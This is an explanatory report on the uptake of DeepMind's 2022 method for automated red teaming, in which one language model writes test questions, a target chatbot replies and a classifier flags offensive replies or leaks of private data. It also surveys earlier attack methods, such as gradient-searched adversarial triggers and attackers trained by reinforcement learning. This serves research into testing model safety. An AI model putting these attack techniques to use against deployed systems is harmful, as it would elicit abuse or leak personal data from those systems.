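# The uptake of DeepMind's 2022 method for red teaming language models with language models

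## How the 2022 method tests one language model with another

Red teaming an AI system means deliberately trying to make it fail, so that its developers find the faults before users do. Until the early 2020s, people did most red teaming of chatbots by hand, typing provocative questions and noting which replies were offensive or dangerous. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated much of this work. One language model wrote the questions, another replied, and a classifier picked out the harmful replies. Red teaming in which software writes the test cases is called automated red teaming.

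Perez and eight colleagues at DeepMind, the London AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, announced their results on the laboratory's website on 7 February 2022. The paper appeared that December in the proceedings of EMNLP, a large conference on language processing. Its opening example was Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016, within 16 hours of its release, after hostile users provoked it into sending racist and sexual messages. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one. Perez and colleagues argued that hand-written tests tend to leave such gaps because human testers are expensive, which limits the number and variety of questions they write.

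### Language models, prompts and training

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It splits the text into short pieces, called tokens, and estimates how likely each possible next token is, given the ones before it. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) write the probability of a whole text as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, $P(X) = \prod_i P(X_i \mid X_{<i})$. To generate text, the program draws a next token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Rae and colleagues built Gopher, the main model in the 2022 experiments. It has 280 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learned from 300 billion tokens of web pages, books, news and code. They also trained five smaller versions, the smallest with 44 million parameters.

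A prompt is the text that someone gives the model to continue. A zero-shot prompt only describes or begins the task, while a few-shot prompt also includes completed examples. Prompting leaves the model's parameters unchanged, whereas fine-tuning changes them by training the model further on a chosen set of examples. Reinforcement learning also changes the parameters, but it uses scores instead of examples. A program scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, usually by estimating a probability, such as the probability that a reply is offensive.

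### The three stages

The attacker model, which Perez and colleagues call the "red LM", generates a test case $x$ by sampling from its probability distribution over texts, $p_r(x)$. The target model replies to $x$ with a text $y$, sampled from its own distribution $p_t(y \mid x)$. The judge then computes a score $r(x, y)$ for the pair, and the test case counts as a failure if the score is above a threshold. The attack success rate is the share of test cases that fail.

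The method uses only the text that the target model returns, so a tester doesn't need access to the model's parameters. The judge can be a trained classifier or a few lines of code that look for the format of a US Social Security number. The authors wanted test cases in well-formed natural language, since a nonsense string that breaks a chatbot reveals little about what ordinary users will encounter. A language model produces fluent text by default. It also responds to prompts, so a tester can target a particular kind of failure by changing the instructions. The authors present this control as a key advantage over searching existing collections of text for difficult inputs.

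The target in most of the experiments was Dialogue-Prompted Gopher, a chatbot that its designers had made by prompting alone. The prompt was a hand-written passage that introduced an assistant named Gopher, described it as respectful, polite and inclusive, and gave a sample conversation in which it behaved that way. The model then continued in the same style with a real user. It had been trained to predict text, with no later training in how to refuse requests. The failure rates below therefore apply to a lightly protected system, and are not estimates for the chatbots that companies later trained at length to decline harmful requests.

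The attacker was Gopher again, with a different prompt. The judge was a third member of the family, a version with 1.4 billion parameters that the team fine-tuned on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) collected these conversations for *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* by having crowdworkers goad chatbots into unsafe replies. People had written and labelled the conversations, so the judge depended on human labour even when no human wrote the test questions. One family of models could fill all three roles partly because, as Rae and colleagues had found, its larger versions produced more toxic text when given toxic prompts and were also better at recognising toxic text.

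### Four ways of writing the test cases

Perez and colleagues tried four ways of generating test questions. The methods differ in how strongly they steer the attacking model toward questions that elicit harmful replies, and in how much variety the questions lose as a result.

Zero-shot generation uses only a one-line prompt. For the main experiment, the prompt was the heading of a numbered list of questions to ask someone, followed by the number 1. The attacker continued the list, and the team cut its output after the first question mark, discarded any output without one, and repeated the process until they had 500,000 different questions. They used nucleus sampling, in which the attacker drew each token only from the most likely ones, which together made up 95% of the probability. This filters out most gibberish and keeps the samples varied. Most of the resulting questions were ordinary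 small talk about work, school, family and hobbies. Finding a prompt for a new kind of test typically took a few minutes of looking at samples and rewording the line. The prompt does not have to be good, because with hundreds of thousands of samples, a small fraction of useful questions is enough to start from.

In stochastic few-shot generation, the program draws five earlier test cases without replacement before each new question and puts them at the start of the attacker's list as examples. The attacker then adds a similar question. The program favours cases with high judge scores by giving a case with score $r$ a weight proportional to $e^{r/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ sets how strong the preference is. The main experiment used $T = 0.1$, so a question whose reply scored 0.9 had $e^{9}/e^{1} = e^{8}$, or about 2,981, times the weight of one whose reply scored 0.1.

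That ratio has to be large because successes are rare. Suppose the 3.7% of zero-shot questions that succeeded all scored 0.9 and the rest all scored 0.1. With $T = 0.1$, each draw would pick a successful question about 99% of the time. With $T = 1$, the ratio shrinks to $e^{0.8}$, or about 2.2, and each draw would pick one only about 8% of the time, so most prompts would contain no successful example. The attacker's parameters stay fixed at either setting, so all the search happens in the choice of examples. The randomness of that choice keeps the prompts, and so the questions, from becoming alike.

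For the supervised learning method, the team fine-tuned the attacker on the zero-shot questions that had drawn offensive replies. They trained on 90% of these, roughly 16,600 questions, and kept the rest to check progress. They made only one pass through the data because repeated passes would have led the attacker to reproduce its training examples.

Reinforcement learning trained the supervised attacker further. The attacker wrote new questions, the judge scored the target's replies, and training shifted the attacker toward questions whose replies scored high. The reward for a question $x$ with reply $y$ was $-\log(1 - r(x, y))$, where $r$ is the judge's probability that the reply is offensive. This reward is about 0.1 at $r = 0.1$, 0.7 at 0.5, 2.3 at 0.9 and 4.6 at 0.99. Because it keeps rising as $r$ approaches 1, the attacker gets more reward for a blatantly offensive reply than for a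 probably offensive one. An output without a question mark received a reward of −3.

Left to itself, this kind of training tends to find one question that works and repeat it. Against that the team added a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another and is zero when the two are identical; here it compares the attacker's next-token probabilities with those it had at the start of reinforcement learning. The quantity that training minimises is

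$$\text{loss} = \alpha \cdot \text{KL penalty} + (1 - \alpha) \cdot \text{actor-critic loss}.$$

The actor-critic term trains the attacker to earn reward. The attacker is the "actor" that writes the question, a "critic" predicts what reward the question will earn, and training raises the probability of questions that beat the prediction. The team tried $\alpha$ at 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3. Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 0.3 cuts the weight of the penalty for drifting relative to that of the reward, $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, by more than a third, from 0.67 to 0.43.

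### Offensive replies from the Gopher chatbot

The 500,000 zero-shot questions drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time, which gave 18,444 failing test cases. The other generators all drew them at a higher rate. For comparison, Perez and colleagues also gave the same chatbot the 2,598 human-written questions that, by their count, open conversations in the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data. They compared equal numbers of questions from each source. The table gives their results for the 280-billion-parameter attacker. Self-BLEU measures how much each question's wording overlaps with that of others from the same source, so a lower figure means more variety.

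| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 |
| Stochastic few-shot, T = 0.1 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 9.0% | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 13.5% | 51.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 19.5% | 79.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84.4 |
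| Human-written | 11.7% | 35.6% | 48.5 |

Few-shot generation looks worthwhile because it doubled the zero-shot rate with almost no loss of variety and no training. Supervised learning raised the rate by one more percentage point, which doesn't seem worth the further loss of variety, though it also supplied the starting point for reinforcement learning.

The attacker trained by reinforcement learning at $\alpha = 0.3$ succeeded more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". The chatbot answers badly when asked what it would do if nobody could see it, and training led the attacker to keep asking about this. Even if every question without the word had succeeded, nearly half of the successes would still have come from this one theme. This is mode collapse, the tendency of a trained attacker to repeat one successful pattern. Later researchers devised rewards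 for variety to counter it. A high attack success rate can therefore mean that the attacker reliably exploits a single weakness, which is of limited use to a developer who wants a list of weaknesses.

The human-written questions were neither clearly better nor clearly worse than the generated ones. At $\alpha = 0.4$, the trained attacker's questions were about as effective and as varied as the crowdworkers'. The zero-shot questions were less than a third as effective as the crowdworkers', but there were so many more of them that they produced 18,444 failures, against about 300 from the human-written questions (11.7% of 2,598). More than a third of the human-written questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of the zero-shot ones and at most about 19% of those from the trained attackers. Crowdworkers told to provoke a chatbot evidently did so by being rude to it, while the zero-shot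 attacker mostly found harmless-looking questions that happened to produce failures.

The pattern of failures was more useful in practice than the count. The team sorted the failing zero-shot questions into 100 clusters by the words they contained. The questions in one cluster invited the chatbot to imagine acting without rules or consequences, and it went along with the premise. In other clusters, questions about favourites or embarrassing moments led to vulgar answers. The team then listed the 100 noun phrases that most strongly predicted that a reply would be judged offensive. Of these, 37 never occur in the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data, which suggests that the automated tests found failures the crowdworkers had not. Some failures could be traced to a cause. For example, the chatbot kept telling a joke about dyslexic people that occurs 546 times in Gopher's training text, and a developer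 could delete it from that text before training the next model.

### Leaked text, contact details, groups and dialogues

Perez and colleagues then changed the judge, the prompt or both to search for other harms. These tests are brief, but they support the claim that the three stages form a general procedure that can find harms other than offensive language.

To look for leaked training data, the researchers reused the replies to the same 500,000 zero-shot cases and flagged any that shared 13 consecutive words with a document in Gopher's training text. They found 1,709 such replies, about one in 300. In 821 of them, the passage occurred exactly once in the training text, so text can leak even if it isn't repeated there. Only 106 replies answered a question that asked for a quotation. In one of the others, the chatbot presented a blogger's list of favourite books as its own.

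For contact details, the attacker received a new one-line prompt for each type of information and wrote 100,000 questions per type. The judge was a search for the right format of digits or characters.

- Phone numbers appeared in 3,206 replies. Of the 2,790 different numbers, 479 were in the training text, and these included about 200 helplines. The chatbot sometimes referred people to a suicide line in the wrong context, and in one example it gave out a hospital's number as its own.
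- Email addresses appeared in 11,683 replies, and 749 of the 5,696 different addresses were in the training text. Some of them belonged to private individuals.
- Social Security numbers appeared in 1,006 replies. Of the 825 different numbers, 32 were in the training text; 31 of these looked like dummies and one was possibly real.
- A home address appeared once, and the chatbot had apparently made it up.

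The authors conclude from the last of these results that the chatbot was at low risk of giving out valid addresses. The result supports this only for questions like the ones they asked and for addresses their search could recognise, which had to include the name of a city from a fixed list of 20,000. An attacker model that asked different kinds of questions, or a search that recognised more addresses, might have found more.

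The test for bias between groups compared many replies, because a single reply can't show that a chatbot treats one group worse than another. Given a few examples from a list of 31, the attacker wrote 10,000 names of groups. It also wrote 100,000 question templates with a blank for the name. Because every group was put into the same set of questions, any difference in the rate of offensive replies must come from the name. The differences were large. Contrary to what most testers would have guessed, the chatbot spoke more offensively about white men and other majority groups than about groups such as Jains or Sufi Muslims. The researchers suspected that the chatbot's prompt, which emphasized respect and inclusion, made it favor groups whose values match that language. The attacker's list also included gnomes and people who like brunch, which is partly why the researchers recommend that a person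 review any bias found this way.

To test whole dialogues, the team had the attacker and the chatbot alternate for up to 16 turns, and generated 4,000 dialogues with each of several methods. With every adversarial method, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on. A reply was also more likely to be offensive when more of the earlier ones had been, an effect that one-question tests cannot detect. This suggests ending a conversation early once the chatbot starts giving offensive replies.

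Some of these tests used human-written material. The question templates were based on 20 offensive questions from the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data. One of the dialogue methods gave the attacker two sample conversations at a time, taken from a set of 85 in which crowdworkers had elicited at least seven offensive replies. Only the zero-shot generator and the methods that build on its output used no hand-written test cases.

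### Whether the idea needed DeepMind's scale

Few organisations in early 2022 could run a model with 280 billion parameters, and fewer could train one as an attacker. The supervised attacker needed 128 cores of Google's specialised TPU chips. For reinforcement learning, the team spread the model over 128 TPU machines and froze 64 of its 80 layers to save memory. If the method had worked only at that size, hardly anyone outside the largest companies could have adopted it.

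In an appendix to the 2022 paper, the team repeated the zero-shot and few-shot experiments against the same large chatbot, using as attacker the 7-billion-parameter Gopher, one-fortieth the size of the original attacker. Its zero-shot questions drew offensive replies 4.3% of the time, slightly more often than the larger attacker's. With few-shot generation, the rate rose as the sampling temperature fell, from 5.4% at $T = 1$ to 9.8% at 0.1, 11.4% at 0.01 and 13.4% at 0.001. At $T = 0.001$, the small attacker, which had not been trained for the task, produced questions that drew offensive replies more often than the human-written ones (13.4% against 11.7%) and were more varied (a Self-BLEU of 33.7 against 48.5, where lower means more variety).

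The share of offensive questions rose along with the success rate, from 4.8% for zero-shot to 36.1% at the lowest temperature, so the small model improved partly because its questions became as offensive as the crowdworkers'. Some of the variety in its questions may also come from odd phrasing or content, since Self-BLEU measures overlap in wording and doesn't check whether the questions make sense. However, the paper describes the small model's questions as well-formed and similar to the large model's.

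Still, other groups could also have used an attacker of this size. Rae and colleagues list earlier models of comparable size from other groups, including Megatron with 8.3 billion parameters and T5 with 11 billion. The team trained only the large attacker with reinforcement learning, so the appendix doesn't show whether a small one would also do well. Many groups could use the simpler part of the method from the start, since it involved a one-line prompt, a pool of scored questions and a weighted draw. The reinforcement learning part required a research project and the hardware to run it.

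### Limits that the authors state, and what they proposed next

Perez and colleagues warn that an attacker model picks up biases from its training text, so it asks often about some people and topics and seldom about others. To compensate, they suggest generating many questions and using prompts aimed at neglected subjects. They also advise testers to study small clusters of failures as closely as large ones, because a failure that is rare among generated questions may be common among real users.

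The judge's errors are the more serious problem. People have to check its output by hand if it flags harmless replies, and whole types of failure go undetected if it misses harmful ones. The judge agreed with the human labels 84.5% of the time on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data. Its accuracy on the chatbot's replies is harder to determine, and false alarms matter more there because offensive replies are scarcer. If a judge wrongly flagged 2% of harmless replies and flagged 3.7% of all replies, more than half of its flags would be mistakes. The 18,444 flagged replies are therefore best treated as candidates. Comparisons between generators are somewhat more reliable because the same judge scored them all, but a generator trained to earn reward from the judge can learn to exploit the judge's errors as well as the target's faults.

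The team caught one such error themselves. The judge at first rated the attacker's questions offensive 3.5 times as often as the chatbot's replies. In its training data, the human, whose task was to provoke, had always spoken first, so the judge had learned to rate whatever came first as offensive more often. When the team put "Hello" before each question so that the question came second, the rate of offensive verdicts fell by a factor of 3.5. If the team had not compared the two rates and questioned the gap, the offensiveness figures for the questions would have been wrong by that factor, and the contrast with the human-written questions would have looked quite different.

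Because of these limits, Perez and colleagues present the method as a complement to manual testing, not a replacement for it. On the DeepMind website they call it "one component alongside many other techniques". They also recognised that it would help attackers. An outsider with a language model can probe a commercial chatbot on a large scale and needs only one success, whereas the defender has to guard against every attack. Inputs that break one model often break others too. However, a developer's own red team can test the model without a query limit, check leaks against the real training text and, most importantly, start before release.

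*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* proposes two kinds of later work, repairs to the target and improvements to the search. The repairs include deleting offensive passages from the training text, blocking certain phrases, adding better examples to the chatbot's prompt, and training the target to be less likely to give its original bad reply. The most ambitious proposal is joint training, in which the attacker repeatedly looks for new failures and the target learns not to repeat them. This resembles a generative adversarial network, where one network produces fakes and another learns to spot them. The researchers expected that joint training might greatly increase the target's robustness, but they ran no experiment on it.

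To improve the search, the researchers encourage "white-box" methods, which use the target's parameters and internal activity to guide the attacker. These methods favour developers over outsiders. The researchers also suggest a judge that recognises many harms at once, since a classifier for hate speech will not detect misinformation. For privacy, they propose rewarding the attacker whenever an established technique for extracting training data succeeds. More speculatively, the website summary suggests looking for harms that researchers have so far only hypothesised in advanced systems, such as inner misalignment, in which a trained system has a goal other than the one its designers intended.

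### Levels of uptake and explanations for a resemblance

A later publication, tool or company can relate to the 2022 paper in four ways. The weakest is a mention, which cites the paper as background or as an example of the field. In a comparison, researchers run one of the paper's generators as a baseline for their own method. An extension reuses part of the method and changes or adds to it. Operational use means running the method, or a recognisable version of it, to test a system that people use or are about to use. One source can relate to the paper in several of these ways, and an extension usually includes a comparison.

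The first three levels correspond closely to categories that researchers already use to sort citations by purpose. For *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field* (2016), annotators labelled the citations in 52 randomly drawn papers and found 1,021 that gave background, 365 that used the cited work's data or methods, 344 that compared and only 22 that extended. A paper can therefore collect many citations while few people build on it, so a citation count alone is weak evidence of descent. *SemanticCite* (2025) treats an extension citation as a sign of "direct intellectual lineage", which is reasonable as long as the citing text specifies what it took from the cited work. *Adapting Pretrained Language Models for Citation Classification via Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) has a separate category for citing papers that the cited work directly motivated,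 and a paper can draw its motivation from Perez and colleagues but take its algorithm from somewhere else. Where only the motivation is visible, "mention" is the safer label. Operational use has no close counterpart in these schemes and is the hardest level to see, because a company that tests a product has no scholarly duty to cite anyone.

A later method may resemble the 2022 one for three reasons. The later team may have known the 2022 work and drawn on it, which is descent. Both teams may have drawn on a shared source. Or the later team may have arrived at the idea without the paper or any particular shared source, which is independent invention. The last two are both parallel work, meaning work that reached a similar method with no evidence of drawing on the 2022 paper.

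Perez and colleagues built their method largely from existing parts, which they credit, so a later work that resembles it may have drawn on the same sources. They took few-shot prompting from the GPT-3 paper of 2020, the KL penalty from work on reinforcement learning published between 2017 and 2019, and the judge's training data and the human baseline from Xu and colleagues. A later attacker that learns by reinforcement under a KL penalty could owe all of that to the same predecessors. The three-stage loop alone is even weaker evidence of descent, since anyone with a capable language model and a classifier might think of connecting them. The more specific choices are stronger evidence: the exponential weighting of earlier failures by judge score, the progression from zero-shot cases through fine-tuning to reinforcement learning, or the same prompt for a list of questions. Two teams are unlikely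 to make these choices independently, so there is a good case for descent when a later work contains them or when its authors credit the 2022 paper for them.

A method that another team published before February 2022 cannot have come from the published paper, but a later publication date does not show that a method did. The cutoff is also slightly imprecise, because people inside DeepMind knew of the method before the public did. A report by Rae and colleagues, dated December 2021, already cites the red-teaming work and describes its use of Gopher to write questions that make the chatbot behave poorly.

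## Earlier and simultaneous work on finding model failures automatically

Most parts of the method that Perez and colleagues published in February 2022 were not new. Since 2018, researchers had used algorithms to search for inputs that make chatbots misbehave. By 2019 they were also paying people to write offensive test messages and training attacker models with reinforcement learning. No earlier method seems to have both used a general-purpose language model as the attacker and run from start to finish without hand-written attacks.

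### People paid to break a model

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (August 2019), Dinan, Humeau and colleagues had people try to write offensive messages that a classifier would accept as harmless, retrained the classifier on the messages that got through, and repeated the process. These messages contained less profanity than existing datasets and relied more on figurative language, negation and knowledge of the world. The target was a filter for offensive language, not a chatbot.

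In October 2020, Xu and colleagues introduced the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data, for which crowdworkers tried to get unsafe replies from the chatbot itself. The crowdworkers also marked each reply as safe or unsafe.

In April 2021, *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, by Bartolo and colleagues, introduced a way to automatically generate trick questions for systems that answer questions about a passage of text. The pipeline selects a passage, identifies a possible answer in it, generates a question, and then filters or relabels the result. Crowdworkers could fool a system trained with the generated questions 8.8% of the time, compared with 17.6% for a system trained without them.

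However, Perez and colleagues say the generator learned from about 50,000 hand-written examples, and they name this as the difference from their own method. The difference matters most when a tester wants to look for a new kind of failure, because someone must first collect new examples for such a generator, while a new one-line prompt for their method takes a few minutes to write.

### Searches for a chosen reply

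He and Glass (2018), in *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models*, asked whether any input at all could make an ordinary chatbot insult or threaten its user. They wrote 1,000 malicious replies by hand and searched for inputs that would produce them. For a target reply $y$ of $m$ words, the search looks for the input $x$ that minimises

$$L(x; y) = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) + \lambda R(x).$$

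The first term is small when the chatbot gives the target reply a high probability. The second, $R(x)$, is small when a separate language model gives the input a high probability, which means the input looks like normal language. Setting $\lambda$ to zero removes this second term.

The program improves the input one word at a time. At each position, it uses the gradient to estimate how different words would change the loss, shortlists 100 replacements, tries each one and keeps the best. It goes through the whole sentence up to 50 times and repeats the search from ten random starting points.

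The chatbots almost never produced a malicious reply when they always chose the most probable next word. But even after training on friendly conversations, they gave many malicious replies a high enough probability that random sampling could produce them. The inputs were usually ungrammatical unless He and Glass included the term for normal language. Like the KL penalty in the 2022 paper, that term keeps an attacker's text close to ordinary writing.

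Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used gradients to find short strings that cause the same failure whatever text follows. Their search starts from a repeated filler word and keeps swapping in tokens that make the desired output more likely. To attack GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, they wrote thirty racist statements and searched for a string that would make the model produce similar text. A string they found using the 117-million-parameter version also worked on the 345-million-parameter one.

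The strings were gibberish, which the similarly named *Universal Adversarial Triggers* paper of 2026 attributes to the algorithm updating each token separately. The 2026 paper also notes that Song and colleagues improved on the method in 2021 by generating the tokens jointly, so researchers were already working on readability before the DeepMind paper.

Both searches need access to the model's parameters to compute the gradient. They also need examples of the bad output in advance, which I think is the more serious restriction for a tester. Such a search can confirm a failure that someone has already imagined, but it would not have discovered that a chatbot gives out a hospital's telephone number as its own.

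### Attackers trained by reinforcement

In September 2019, Liu, Liu and colleagues at Michigan State University described in *Say What I Want* a network that takes a desired reply and writes a message meant to elicit it from a chatbot. Their method removed the need for the chatbot's gradients because, like the 2022 method, it uses only the text that the chatbot returns. They trained the network first on 160,000 pairs of Twitter posts and chatbot replies, then by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on how similar in meaning the chatbot's reply was to the desired one.

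In *Chat as Expected*, from May 2020, the same group (Liu, Derr and colleagues, 2020) started their attacker from a language model they had trained on about 1.9 million sentences from Twitter. They cited Tay as a motivation, as Perez and colleagues did two years later. In one task, the attacker had to get a chatbot to use a particular word with an input of at most five words. It succeeded for 65% of common words and 30% of malicious ones. To speed up learning, the group alternated reinforcement learning with supervised training on the most successful inputs so far, which resembles the supervised stage DeepMind's attacker went through before reinforcement learning.

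Neither attacker could look for offensive replies in general, because the reward depended on a particular word or sentence. Yu and Sagae solved this problem in *Automatically Exposing Problems with Neural Dialog Models* (September 2021), five months before the DeepMind paper, by taking the reward from a safety classifier, so that any unsafe reply would earn it. Much of the classifier's training data came from Xu and colleagues, as did the training data for DeepMind's judge.

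Their target was BlenderBot, a chatbot from Facebook. The attacker was BlenderBot as well, with a set of trainable vectors placed before the conversation to influence what it wrote next. Training changed these vectors and left the chatbot's parameters alone. In the fullest version, the reward for a prompt $x$ with reply $y$ was

$$R(x) = r(y) - \text{KL}(x) - w\,r(x).$$

Here $r(y)$ is the classifier's score for the reply, and the KL term penalises prompts that the unmodified BlenderBot would be unlikely to write. The last term, which has weight $w$ and was not in DeepMind's reward, penalises prompts that are themselves unsafe.

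Human raters judged about 150 exchanges. They found 9.2% of the replies unsafe when the unmodified BlenderBot wrote the prompts, 22.4% after reinforcement learning without a penalty on unsafe prompts, and 26.3% after reinforcement learning with the penalty. The increase over the unmodified model is large enough to take seriously, but the two trained versions differ by only about six replies. With the penalty, 17.1% of the prompts were unsafe, close to the unmodified model's 16.5%. The raters also scored the language quality of these prompts about the same, at 3.88 out of 5 against 3.98 for the unmodified model.

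Yu and Sagae then replaced the safety classifier with one that detects contradictions. The share of contradictory replies rose from 12.6% to 28.1%, but only when they trained the attacker on the test conversations. Longer training led to mode collapse, with the attacker relying on a few stock openings, so they stopped training early.

Perez and colleagues mention this work once, in a list of papers on eliciting offensive text. They then write that earlier work generally finds inputs that look arbitrary or unintelligible. That describes Wallace and colleagues well, but not Yu and Sagae, whose prompts were coherent and who also set out to expose systematic faults. The DeepMind paper therefore understates how close earlier work had come to its method.

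Yu and Sagae's method still differed from DeepMind's. Its attacker was a modified copy of the target, so a tester needed access to the target's internals. In the safety tests, each attack continued a conversation from the crowdworkers' data. A tester also couldn't ask for questions on a particular subject without retraining the vectors with a different reward.

### Adaptive testing with GPT-3

Ribeiro and Lundberg's *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (2022) describes AdaTest, a Microsoft tool in which OpenAI's GPT-3 writes tests and a person decides which to keep. The user starts with a few tests on one topic. The program selects several of them, seven by default, by failure score, variety and chance. It puts these into a prompt, tending to place the high-scoring ones last, where they influence GPT-3 most. GPT-3 then writes a batch of new tests, typically 25 to 150. The program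 runs these on the target model and sorts them by score, and the user keeps the valid ones among the top few for the next round.

AdaTest's way of generating tests is very close to DeepMind's stochastic few-shot generation, which also fills a prompt with randomly chosen earlier cases and favours the successful ones. AdaTest can also use a classifier to judge outputs, for example to check whether generated text is toxic. The main difference is that AdaTest keeps a person in the loop. In Ribeiro and Lundberg's user studies, experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with an earlier testing tool, and people without technical training found about ten times as many as with an interface for writing tests by hand.

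The paper appeared at a conference that began on 22 May 2022, and it does not cite the DeepMind paper. The idea is very unlikely to have travelled from DeepMind to Microsoft, even though the DeepMind paper was published first. NLP Summit's *Adaptive Testing of NLP models*, an earlier announcement of a talk by Ribeiro, already describes AdaTest and its use of GPT-3 to find bugs. John Snow Labs, which organised the summit, lists the talk in its programme for October 2021, four months before the DeepMind paper.

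The announcement does not explain how AdaTest chose the examples for its prompts, so it doesn't show which team first thought of feeding successful tests back to the attacker. The two teams most likely had the idea separately. A later tool that reuses its best attacks may therefore have taken the idea from either paper or from neither. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023), which presents an extended version of AdaTest, cites both papers.

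### ToxiGen and adversarial training

In March 2022, a month after the DeepMind paper, *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel et al., 2022) released 274,186 statements that GPT-3 had written about 13 minority groups, about half of them toxic and half benign. The statements were meant to test and improve hate speech classifiers, which often miss subtle insults and flag harmless sentences that mention a minority.

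For most statements, the team only gave GPT-3 examples to imitate. For 14,174 statements, they also used a classifier to steer the writing. The program chose each word by adding two equally weighted scores, one for how probable the word was according to GPT-3 and one for how strongly the classifier favored the wrong label. In a comparison on 125 prompts, the classifier mislabeled 26.4% of the statements written with steering and 16.8% of those written without it.

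ToxiGen had a model-written attack and an automatic score, but it targeted a classifier and relied on human examples. The team collected 20 to 50 benign sentences for each group and built similar sets of toxic ones, starting from hate forums and Reddit. The main text does not mention the DeepMind paper. The team could hardly have planned, generated and evaluated a dataset of this size in a month, so the work must have been well under way in February.

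In May 2022, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They wanted a classifier that would catch every story continuation in which a character gets hurt. They attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it after each. Contractors wrote the first attacks by hand, GPT-3 paraphrased them for the second round, and contractors using a tool that suggested word changes wrote the third. After all three rounds, contractors without the tool needed 44 minutes on average to find a new failure, up from 20.

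GPT-3 played a smaller part here than in AdaTest or ToxiGen, and it could not work alone. Human labellers found an injury in only 21% of the 12,514 paraphrases in the training set, compared with 46% of the 1,492 hand-written attacks. The paraphrases still supplied more injuries in total, about 2,600 against 700, but someone had to read them all to find the ones that contained an injury. The team say they relied mainly on people because their task had no automatic source of correct answers.

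Ziegler and colleagues name the work of Dinan and colleagues as the closest to their own. They also thank Ethan Perez, the lead author of the DeepMind paper, for reading a draft, so their work may not be independent of DeepMind's.

### Anthropic's human red team

Perez has a still closer connection to a study that the AI company Anthropic published on 22 August 2022, since he is one of its authors. For Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues had people attack models of three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. They tested four types of model at these sizes:

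- a plain language model
- a language model with a prompt that told it to be helpful, honest and harmless
- a model with rejection sampling, which generates several replies and returns one that scores well for harmlessness
- a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's preferences between replies determine the reward

The RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, but size made no clear difference for the other three types. DeepMind's target was a prompted chatbot, one of those three types, and the Anthropic results suggest that a larger model of the same type would have been no safer. They also suggest that an attack that succeeds against a prompted chatbot may fail against a large RLHF model.

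Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks, giving later researchers a second large collection of human attacks in addition to the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data. The harmful replies ranged from offensive language to subtler, non-violent unethical content.

The study is little evidence of whether other groups would have automated red teaming on their own, because one of its authors had already done so. It does show that people who knew the automated method well still found human red teaming worthwhile.

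### Which parts were new

The table lists the earliest known source for each part of the 2022 method. The dates refer to the first public version.

| Part of the method | Earliest known source | Difference from the 2022 method |
|---|---|---|
| A model writes the inputs | Liu and colleagues, September 2019 | The model had to be given a target reply |
| A prompted large language model writes the inputs | Ribeiro and Lundberg, talk in October 2021 | A person filtered the tests |
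| No hand-written attacks or target replies | Perez and colleagues, February 2022 | – |
| Automatic check of the reply | He and Glass, September 2018 | The check compared replies with a fixed list |
| Trained classifier as the judge and source of reward | Yu and Sagae, September 2021 | The attacker was a modified copy of the target |
| Attacker trained by reinforcement | Liu and colleagues, September 2019 | The reward was similarity to a target reply |
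| KL penalty on the attacker | Yu and Sagae, September 2021 | Training changed added vectors, not the model |
| Attacks within a dialogue | Xu and colleagues, October 2020 | People wrote the attacks |
| A model writes the attacker's side of a whole dialogue | Perez and colleagues, February 2022 | – |

Only two rows belong to the DeepMind team, and both need qualifying because the team's judge and one of its dialogue methods relied on crowdworkers' conversations. The paper's main contribution was to combine the parts, run them at large scale and compare four ways of generating test cases under the same conditions.

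### Whether the idea was about to appear anyway

Several teams came close to DeepMind's method within a few months of each other. Yu and Sagae published in September 2021, Ribeiro spoke in October, and ToxiGen appeared the following March. These teams worked on different problems, and the most likely common cause is that language models had become good enough to write useful tests. Microsoft gives this explanation for its own tool in *Partnering people with large language models to find and fix bugs*, where it describes models like GPT-3 as an opportunity to combine the strengths of human-led and automated testing. Perez and colleagues cite three papers from 2021 in which language models helped crowdworkers write examples, and leaving out the crowdworkers was a short step from there.

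However, several teams could have taken this step and did not. The GPT-3 paper, which made few-shot prompting widely known, came out in May 2020, about 20 months before the DeepMind paper. Ribeiro and Lundberg had a capable model, a prompt full of earlier failures and an automatic score. But they deliberately kept a person in the loop because they had found that tests written by language models are often invalid, and they considered fully automatic methods too narrow.

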